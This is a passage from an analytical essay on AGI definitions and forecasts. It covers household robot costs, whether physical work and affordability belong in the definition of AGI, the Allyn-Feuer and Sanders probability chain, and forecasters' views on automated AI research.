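| GigaAI SeeLight S1 | About $15,000 | A two-armed wheeled robot, due in shops in June 2027 |
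| 1X Neo | $20,000 | A two-legged humanoid |

The price of the SeeLight S1 comes from Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*, and the other prices come from New Atlas' *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*. New Atlas suggests that the Weave and 1X robots may rely on remote operators for some tasks. None of these robots can reliably clear a table alone, so they don't contradict Kurzweil.

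To compare a robot's cost with a cleaner's hourly rate, suppose the robot works one hour a day for five years, or 1,825 hours. A $100,000 robot would cost about $55 an hour and a $20,000 robot about $11, before repairs and supervision. If repairs cost 10% of the purchase price each year, the $20,000 robot would cost about $16 an hour.

According to Newsit, customers in San Francisco pay an average of $85 an hour for a human cleaner, compared with $30 for one of Tau's robots. Even the $100,000 robot looks cheap next to the $85 rate, but the cleaner's own wage may be much lower. If a household could hire someone directly for $20 an hour, a robot would have to cost less than $36,500 to be cheaper, even if it never needed repairs.

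Supervision affects the hourly cost more than the robot's price does. A remote operator who earns $20 an hour and controls one robot at a time raises the cost of the $20,000 robot from $11 to $31 an hour. Halving the robot's price would save only about $5.50 an hour, while having the operator supervise five robots at once would save $16. Slow work increases the operator's pay for each job, which comes to $60 if the robot takes three hours to do what a cleaner does in one.

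Running the AI can also be expensive and slow. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* puts the cost of Astra at roughly $1 per million tokens. Even simulated tasks that it nearly always completed took about a million tokens and nearly an hour per attempt. Longer tasks took about nine million tokens and nearly two hours. A dollar per attempt is not much, but few families would want to wait an hour for each small part of a chore.

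Tau charges $30 an hour, about what a $20,000 robot and a $20-an-hour operator would cost. That may be a coincidence, since Tau hasn't said that $30 covers its costs. It also has another reason to send robots into homes, because it uses the footage to train its models. The service is very small. Tau had eight humanoids in August and used most of them for development. According to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, an adult has to stay home for the whole visit.

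Robot motors and hands are unlikely to get cheaper the way chips have. Engineers made computation cheaper largely by shrinking transistors, so that more fit on each piece of silicon. They can't shrink a robot's arm the same way, because it still has to lift a casserole dish. Its motors and gears need a certain amount of metal, and its fingers need careful assembly.

Mass production can still bring the price down a lot. For many manufactured goods, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. *What is a humanoid robot?* cites an estimate that companies shipped 16,500 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, about 4.5 times as many as a year earlier. If that growth continued for three years and costs fell by 20% with each doubling, a $20,000 robot would cost about $4,700 in late 2029, or about $10,000 if costs fell by only 10%. But companies would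 then have to sell about 1.5 million humanoids a quarter, and people are unlikely to buy that many unless the robots can do the chores.

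## Must a general intelligence handle physical work, and be affordable, to count?

Kurzweil's standard for AGI requires it to do household chores and be affordable. Many forecasters leave out one or both requirements, so two people can agree about how fast AI is improving and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. It adds that researchers have no generally accepted test, and the proposals it lists differ over whether a machine needs a body. The Turing test requires only conversation, while Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar home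 and make coffee.

### Definitions and dates

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used a demanding standard. They surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Of these, 1,714 estimated when machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 answered a similar question about every *occupation*. Both questions concerned feasibility, so a machine would count even if nobody had started using it.

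The forecasting website Metaculus includes one physical task in its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. An AI has to assemble a large model Ferrari from written instructions, and it also has to pass a difficult Turing test, among other things. A single demonstration is enough and the question sets no price limit, so a $10 million robot that ruined nine kits and finished the tenth would qualify. Even one successful assembly may be hard for now, since a model car has many small parts that must fit together, and GPT-6 Astra never managed to insert a plug when it controlled robots.

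Two well-known research papers leave out both conditions. *Levels of AGI*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, rates a system separately on how many things it can do and how well it does them, and treats physical ability as optional. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors ask whether a system matches the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score it on ten broad abilities. Their definition doesn't require physical skills, but one of the visual tests involves spotting impossible events in videos. The definition comes close to accepting claim (c), that general intelligence requires physical understanding, while rejecting claim (d), that it requires a body.

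The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI with a limit on cost but no requirement for physical work. The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, in April and May 2026.

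FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) sets a stricter condition on price. It collects published forecasts of when AI will do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, although this definition only loosely fits what some of the forecasters were predicting, as the paper notes. Every forecaster included who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

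Other recent forecasts cover only work at a computer. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis expects human-level cognition in two to three years. In November 2026, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer.

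| Definition | Physical tasks required | Cost condition | Date forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, every task | Yes | Cheaper than human workers | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Grace and colleagues, every occupation | Yes | Cheaper than human workers | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus | One, a model car | None | September 2032 (as of March 2026) |
| *Levels of AGI* | No | None | None |
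| Hendrycks and co-authors | No | None | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | At most five times the cost of human labor | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| FutureSearch | No | Cheaper than people | Varies by forecaster |
| AI Futures Project | No | None stated | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | No | None stated | 2028 or 2029 |

The Metaculus date changes a lot. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says it moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. Longterm Wiki shows it had moved back to September 2032 by March 2026.

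The institute's dates are also later than they look, because they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Its median expert gave that only an 80% chance, and the median date if it happens is 2050. A forecaster who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The forecasts are also for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which might be a while after somebody builds it.

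Stricter definitions don't reliably get later dates. The institute's panel could ignore physical work and allow a generous price, but its experts still gave a later date than the 2023 researchers gave for AI doing every task. The two groups answered different questions more than two years apart, so we can't use the table to work out how many years a physical requirement adds. That would require putting both versions of a question to similar people at the same time.

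### Why two similar questions got such different dates

Grace and colleagues did something close to that, and the forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. This is strange because jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

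*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in the series, found a gap similar to the one in 2023. Its respondents put full automation of labor 122 years away, compared with about 45 years for machines that could do every task.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people how much each one involves. Some may also have estimated when employers would *adopt* the machines, although the question told them not to.

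Another suggestion is that people think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". If so, the extra 69 years would partly reflect how hard researchers expect robotics to be. The jobs they named as likely to be among the last to be automated give some reason to doubt this, since people thinking mainly of robotics would surely have named more manual jobs, such as plumber and electrician. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom work with their hands, came third with 56, and management came fourth.

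These forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, while others gave the chance that it would be reached by a fixed year. For machines that can do every task, the first method put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Given that difference, it would be a mistake to read 2116 as a careful estimate of when robots will catch up.

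The survey is also out of date, more so for thinking than for physical work. Respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. About three years later, as AGI Society reports, OpenAI proposed a solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI said that an internal model had generated the proof and that GPT-6 Astra had then formalized and verified it. Respondents expected AI to need 17 years to install the electrical wiring in a new house, and that forecast could still be about right.

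### A forecast that multiplies ten probabilities

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that cost will hold AGI back. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who did so at OpenAI, wrote it for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation defined AGI as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". The judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

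Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpreted human cost as $25 an hour. That has to cover running the AI, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the cost of training. They then listed ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
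| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Companies produce enough chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
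| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The limit on running costs lowers the estimate more than any other condition. Removing it would raise the estimate to 2.5%, while removing only the robot requirement would raise it to just 0.7%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were fairly optimistic about robot bodies. If $10 of the $25 an hour goes on a body that lasts 20,000 hours, the body can cost $200,000. Home robots already sell for a tenth of that or less, although none can reliably clear a table.

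They based their 16% for running costs on an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second. A leading Nvidia chip of 2023 could usefully do about 10¹⁵, and they assumed it would rent for $2.50 an hour. Matching a brain would therefore take 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Costs would have to fall roughly 100,000-fold to be comfortably below $25 an hour.

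They didn't think better chips could do most of that. They gave a 50% chance that chips would become about ten times as cost-effective, 40% for 100 times, 6% for 1,000 times, and 2% for 10,000 times or more, with the last 2% for no improvement. The rest would have to come from an AGI that needs far less computing than a brain. They were so unsure about this that they divided the possibilities into ten steps, each ten times the one before, and gave each a 10% chance. Only the four lowest can lead to a cheap AGI:

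| Calculations per second an AGI needs | Improvement in chips required | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or fewer | 10 times | 10% × 98% = 9.8% |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 times | 10% × 48% = 4.8% |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 times | 10% × 8% = 0.8% |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,000 times | 10% × 2% = 0.2% |

These add up to 15.6%, or about 16%. The calculation rejects combinations that come out at exactly $25, which is reasonable because training and robots must fit in the same budget. Accepting them would raise the 16% to about 25% and the final answer to about 0.6%.

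### Three objections

The probabilities of the ten steps can be multiplied even if, as critics have complained, the steps aren't independent. The chance that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B | A), whether or not they are related, so each step's probability has to be estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their estimates are conditional in this way. For instance, they assumed that in a world close to AGI, companies would build chip factories faster and governments would be more likely to regulate.

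Doing this properly ten times in a row is difficult, though, because one piece of good luck can satisfy several conditions. If an AGI needs 10¹⁶ calculations per second instead of 10¹⁸, it costs a hundredth as much to run, and the world needs a hundredth as many chips. AI that learns faster than people could also speed up research on chips and robots. If the ten numbers were in fact unconditional, and the steps tended to succeed or fail together, the true probability could be as high as 16%, the smallest of the ten.

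The method also gives a low probability unless every step is very likely. Ten steps with an 80% chance each multiply to about 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they think they avoided the usual mistakes.

The second objection is that the definition is too strict. The contest's organizers had said they were really interested in the threat AI might pose to humanity, and an AI doesn't need to be cheap or have a body to be dangerous. One critic therefore dropped the conditions about running costs and robots, which raises the estimate to 0.40% / (0.16 × 0.60) ≈ 4.2%. Dropping the condition about chips and power as well raises it to 4.2% / 0.46 ≈ 9.0%.

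Even 9% may be too low on this looser definition. Each later probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the 70% chance of avoiding regulation applies to a world in which cheap AGI is already threatening people's jobs. Governments might do less about an AGI that only a few laboratories could afford. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included price because they distinguish dangers that come from doing something exceptional once, for which cost hardly matters, from dangers that come from AI doing ordinary work on a huge scale.

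The most damaging objection is that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took a figure for the brain's computing speed near the top of the range that other researchers had proposed. Ajeya Cotra, whose work on AI timelines Open Philanthropy published, had estimated about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. If she was right, a single chip rented for $2.50 an hour could already do as much computing as a brain in 2023, and the remaining problem was software.

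They give two main reasons for their higher figure. In one study, it took a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single real one. Real neurons also process inputs that don't lead them to fire, and estimates based on counting firings leave out that work. A critic replied that, by this estimate, matching human vision should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on many measurable visual tasks. The authors answered that they don't think an AI has to imitate neurons in detail, which is why their range extends so far below their estimate for the brain. They still gave the four lowest steps only a 40% chance.

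### What AI work costs in 2026

Wiblin reports that by January 2026 some AI agents cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer. He draws on the philosopher Toby Ord, who has studied how much of AI's recent progress came from spending more on each answer. That hourly cost is more than ten times the maximum Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would accept, but about a thousandth of their lower figure for 2023.

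These agents weren't AGI, and one that could do everything might need much more computing. But if an agent costs $300 an hour and all of that pays for chips at $2.50 an hour, it uses 120 chips, or about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, which is in the second row of the table above. If AGI also needs about 10¹⁷, the chance of meeting the cost condition rises from 16% to 48%, and the final answer from 0.4% to 1.2%. So the estimate of running costs looks too pessimistic, but correcting it in this way still leaves the answer far below the judges' 10%. Getting a much higher number also requires rejecting some of the other steps, or the definition.

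An hourly price can be misleading, because AI may work faster or slower than a person. Astra cost about $1 an hour when it controlled simulated robots, but it could spend nearly the whole hour on one small task. If a person would do the same task in two minutes, Astra would cost about $30 for each hour of human work.

Ord's findings suggest that the best AI will stay expensive for a while. Wiblin reports that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think, which the user pays for every time. Agents learned to complete longer software tasks, but the cost rose exponentially with task length. Developers could go from almost no thinking time to a minute per question quite cheaply, but the world doesn't have enough chips for 100 times that much thinking in everyday use.

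The cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, however. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an essay in which Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind writes that the computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, while training algorithms have become three to six times as efficient each year. If this continues, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today might need $1,000 of it in ten years, a fall of about fourfold a year.

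At that rate, an agent that costs $300 an hour would fall below $25 in less than two years. If chips were the only thing improving, it would take about six years. The actual time could be somewhere in between, since savings in training don't always make a model cheaper to run. Wiblin's point and Genewein's are compatible because developers tend to spend their savings on longer reasoning, so the newest abilities are expensive even as last year's get cheaper.

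The cost of training matters less if people use the AI a lot. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning may be a millionth as efficient, per unit of computing, as learning to predict the next word. But a developer that spent $10 billion on training would add only $1 an hour to the price if the model worked for 10 billion hours. If it worked for 100 million hours, training would add $100 an hour.

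### Definition, delay and economic effect

Including a price in the definition of AGI makes whether a machine qualifies depend on things outside the machine. Suppose an agent costs $300 an hour and does the work of an engineer who costs $200. It would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's price condition, which allows up to $1,000, but fail those set by Grace and colleagues, FutureSearch, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Metaculus sets no price condition. If the engineer's pay then rose to $350, the agent would become cheaper than the engineer even though its abilities hadn't changed.

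Wages also vary widely between countries. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that about 90% of the world's workers earn less than $25 an hour, and that an AI would have to cost around $1 an hour to undercut the median worker. Under a strict "cheaper than people" rule, the same AI might count as generally intelligent in San Francisco but not in Dhaka. It therefore seems better to leave price out when asking what a machine can do, and to state it separately when asking who will use it. A very loose price limit like the institute's does less harm, since it mainly rules out systems that almost nobody could afford to run.

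A physical requirement is easier to defend as part of the definition, because clearing a table is at least something a machine can or can't do. Whether to include it depends on what the forecast is for. A forecast of when AI will take over scientific research can leave out household chores, but a forecast of when people will stop needing to work would be badly wrong if it left out physical jobs.

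Cost can also delay the everyday use of AGI after the first one is built. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think an expensive AGI is much more likely by 2043 than a cheap one. Critics expect the delay to be short, because an expensive AGI could work on making itself cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that it would help, but they doubt it could replace the silicon transistor within 15 years, since new chip technologies have usually taken more than a decade to go from prototype to mass production. Software can improve without new factories, so the delay would probably be shorter for desk work than for physical work.

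Finally, cost and supply limit the *economic effect* of an AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that doing a tenth of the world's work with AI would take about a trillion hours of AI labor a year. They thought that even with chips 100 times better than those of 2023, this might require between 300,000 and 30 million silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Nvidia was then using perhaps 20,000 a year for its AI chips.

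Building enough robots would be at least as hard. If most of that work needs a body and each body lasts 20,000 hours, factories would have to make about 40 million robots a year. In the third quarter of 2026, companies shipped humanoids at a rate of about 66,000 a year, so production would have to grow around 600-fold. An AI that could do any job might therefore do only a small share of the physical ones for years. It could affect mathematics much sooner, because a proof only has to be found once, and a laboratory might be willing to pay a million dollars for it.

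## How have forecasters and laboratory leaders answered the argument?

Few forecasters or heads of AI companies have replied to Kurzweil by name, but most have taken a position on his premises, because it is hard to predict when AGI will arrive without deciding whether it must understand physical objects or be able to handle them. Some expect AI to do nearly all desk work first and build the robots afterwards. Others think AI mainly lacks the ability to keep learning. Yann LeCun agrees with Kurzweil that AI needs to understand the physical world, but thinks this will take new methods.

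### Desk work first, robots later

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei described the AI he expects as "a country of geniuses in a data center", made up of millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Each copy could do whatever a person can do remotely with a keyboard, a mouse and the internet. It would have no body but could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

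Amodei's standard therefore leaves out Kurzweil's first premise, that an AGI can do household chores. It still requires physical understanding, since anyone who runs a chemistry laboratory from a desk has to know what happens when a flask tips over. Amodei seems to expect an AI to gain that kind of knowledge along with its other abilities.

In early 2026, Amodei told Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he thought the geniuses were just a few years away. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, gives his estimate as a 90% chance within ten years. One of his remaining doubts was about tasks whose results are hard to check. Patel suggested that if models need checkable tasks to learn from, they aren't really general. Amodei replied that what models learn on checkable tasks already carries over to other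 tasks, and that even if this stopped, AI would still master everything checkable.

Clearing a dinner table doesn't obviously fall on either side of this line. A camera can check whether the table is empty and the glasses are unbroken, but each attempt is slow.

Matthew Barnett, who studies the economics of AI, argues that AI could automate much of the economy without robots. How much that would raise output depends on how well extra desk work can make up for a shortage of physical work. Suppose desk work is a third of the economy and becomes free and unlimited, while the amount of physical work stays the same. In a standard economic model, total output is then multiplied by

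(2/3)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where σ, a number below 1, measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. If σ is 0.5, output rises by only 50%, because the best kitchen designs in the world are of limited use without people to install them. If σ is 0.8, output rises fivefold. Former office workers could also take up physical jobs, which would raise it further. So Barnett can be right that the effect would be enormous, but only if the two kinds of work replace each other fairly easily. His argument also leaves Kurzweil's point about AGI untouched, because an AI could transform the economy without being able to do everything people do.

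### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, whose members include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has produced the most detailed forecast in which robots come last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the group's best-known scenario, from 2025. In it, AI agents that write code speed up AI research in 2027, superintelligence follows by early 2028, and AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029.

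Kurzweil gives the same year for his household robot, but in the scenario superintelligence comes first and speeds up the automation of everything else.

Since then the group has built a mathematical model and revised its forecasts several times. They concern three milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
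- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI.

None of the three requires a body. These are the median dates that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland gave for the first:

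| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain the April revision. Their main evidence was the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is how long a person would need for a software task that the AI completes in half its attempts. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of this horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the horizon he expected an Automated Coder to need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

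It's hard to know which time horizon would be long enough, so in August the group added a method that avoids the question. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from the "uplift" U, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that U − 1 grows exponentially. If it doubles every d months, the wait for an Automated Coder is

d × log₂[(U at the milestone − 1) / (U today − 1)].

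Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a milestone of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. (His overall median is earlier because it also draws on other methods.)

The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows. In a survey, Anthropic's staff put it at about 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. In a study, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, put it between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this range was too low. An uplift of 1.2 would lengthen the wait to about 33 months. The forecasters acknowledge the uncertainty. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

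The group's largest change came in November. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that AI progress there was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

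All the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Most of their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Zvi thinks 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and criticizes people for needing METR to tell them what the companies had already been reporting.

Of the views covered here, Kokotajlo's comes closest to answering Kurzweil directly. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy within months. Companies would convert car factories to make robots, as governments converted factories in wartime. The systems would then control the robots from a data center as they weld and build. As an intermediate step, the systems might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over the phone.

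If AI can coach human workers, general intelligence could require physical understanding (claim (c)) without requiring a body (claim (d)). An AI that tells a builder where to put a beam can rely on the builder to place it, but the AI still has to know whether the beam will hold. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore still depends on AI acquiring the understanding Kurzweil says it lacks, which Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to do quickly.

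### Learning on the job

Demis Hassabis agrees with Kurzweil that an AGI must understand the physical world, but he thinks other abilities are missing too. In April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and long-term reasoning, and put the chance that AGI will need another breakthrough at about 50-50.

Continual learning means learning from experience after training has finished. The weights of today's leading models normally stay fixed while people use them. Suppose a kitchen robot breaks a glass on Monday because it didn't account for grease on the glass. A person would learn from the accident without retraining, but the robot will make the same mistake on Tuesday unless it wrote itself a note or its developers have retrained it.

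Hassabis therefore accepts (c) but rejects (d), since he defines AGI by cognitive abilities. He expects human-level cognition in 2028 or 2029, which is close to Kurzweil's date. But his longer list is a reason to doubt Kurzweil's assumption that nothing else is missing. For example, a robot with perfect intuitive physics might still be a poor housekeeper if it couldn't remember from one day to the next where the plates go.

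David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that training on human data can't take AI far beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn over long periods from their own actions, with rewards based on measurable results in the world rather than human judgment.

Silver and Sutton's view resembles Kurzweil's complaint that AI gets its physics "from the wording", but it is broader. Their argument doesn't single out physics or require a body, because an agent can also gain experience by running programs or managing a budget. It does suggest that an agent will learn about plates best by handling them.

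Patel put Sutton's view to Amodei, who called it an interesting puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He thinks models start as blank slates in ways that people don't, and that what they learn within a single session falls somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. The ARC-AGI-3 games partly support him, since the best models now work out unfamiliar rules by experimenting. But a game is short compared with a job, and the scores rose when the models could keep more of their earlier reasoning, roughly as one would expect if memory were a problem.

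### LeCun, Erdil and two kinds of delay

LeCun accepts Kurzweil's premises that AI doesn't understand the physical world and that general intelligence requires such understanding, but he rejects the premise that the necessary work is already known. He thinks developers need a different architecture, such as JEPA. If he is right, improving today's language models won't make artificial general intelligence arrive sooner.

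Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also gives late dates, but for a different reason. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo, he gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. His median used to be much later. In 2025 he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

When asked why he doubts that superintelligence will arrive soon, Erdil said, without mentioning physics, that he and Kokotajlo differ mainly in how much they believe in a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself rapidly with a fixed number of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

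Erdil is fairly optimistic about simple robots. He expects that by next year AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, and will beat any video game on the online store Steam. So he could agree with Kurzweil about a robot that clears tables in 2029 and still think that full automation is more than ten years further off.

His 2040 date is also closer to Kokotajlo's dates than it looks, because it is for full automation, which presumably includes plumbing and nursing. The AI Futures Project's milestones don't include such work. Patel noted that the two men agreed on more than he had expected.

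### Can automated research close the gap?

If AI becomes better than people at AI research, it might itself solve the problem of understanding the physical world. Kurzweil, Hassabis and LeCun could then all be right about what AI lacks today, and the gap might hardly affect when artificial general intelligence arrives.

Patel became convinced of the first part of this in the autumn of 2026. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument goes roughly like this:

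1. AI improves fastest where results are easy to check. In mathematics, it went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.
2. Results in AI research are also easy to check, because a researcher can measure whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter.
3. So AI will soon be as good at AI research as the best people.
4. Automated research will then compress several years of progress into one.
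5. The resulting models will be better at everything, including things that are hard to check.

The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that this is a bigger weakness in mathematics than in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mainly want to know what works. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many already knew about its main ingredient. An AI that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner.

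Steps 4 and 5 are more doubtful. Step 4 depends on whether research speeds up faster than the problems get harder. Suppose it takes 12 months to double the efficiency of AI software. If each doubling makes research twice as fast but makes the next doubling 1.5 times as hard, the next one takes nine months, the one after that less than seven, and so on. In theory, any number of doublings could then happen within four years. But if each doubling makes the next one three times as hard, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though the researchers are getting faster.

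The evidence is mixed on whether AI research will keep accelerating. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, takes a middle position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make it much easier to try out ideas but won't make the models very different in nature.

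Step 5 involves the physical world. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do the job of his video editor. He expects this to change because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. Similarly, the robot model π0.7 is built on a vision-language model, and better learning methods would probably help robots too.

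Patel's other evidence gives less support to the case for robots. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the text collections and network designs that developers used between 2019 and 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without knowing much about any other subject.

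Patel takes this as a reply to people who think data will hold AI research back. But filtering works only on data that already exists. People had written trillions of words before anyone trained a language model, whereas almost nobody has recorded the forces on their fingertips while washing dishes. Simulated data would have the friction problem Goldberg described.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

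Mathematics may also be a poor guide for a reason unrelated to bodies. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review that 80,000 Hours recorded in July, Wiblin distinguishes clean tasks from messy ones. A clean task is well defined and gives quick feedback. In a messy task, a person has to decide what deserves attention and may not find out for months whether the decision was good.

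The review gathers several tests, listed here from cleaner to messier:

| Test | How AI did |
|---|---|
| GDPval: well-specified tasks from 44 professions | AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2: running a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | Made about $10,000, while a good human player might make over $60,000 |
| AA-Briefcase: a month of office work with thousands of files | The best model fully completed about 3% of tasks |
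| A real shop in San Francisco | Its bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |
| A real café in Stockholm | Its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |

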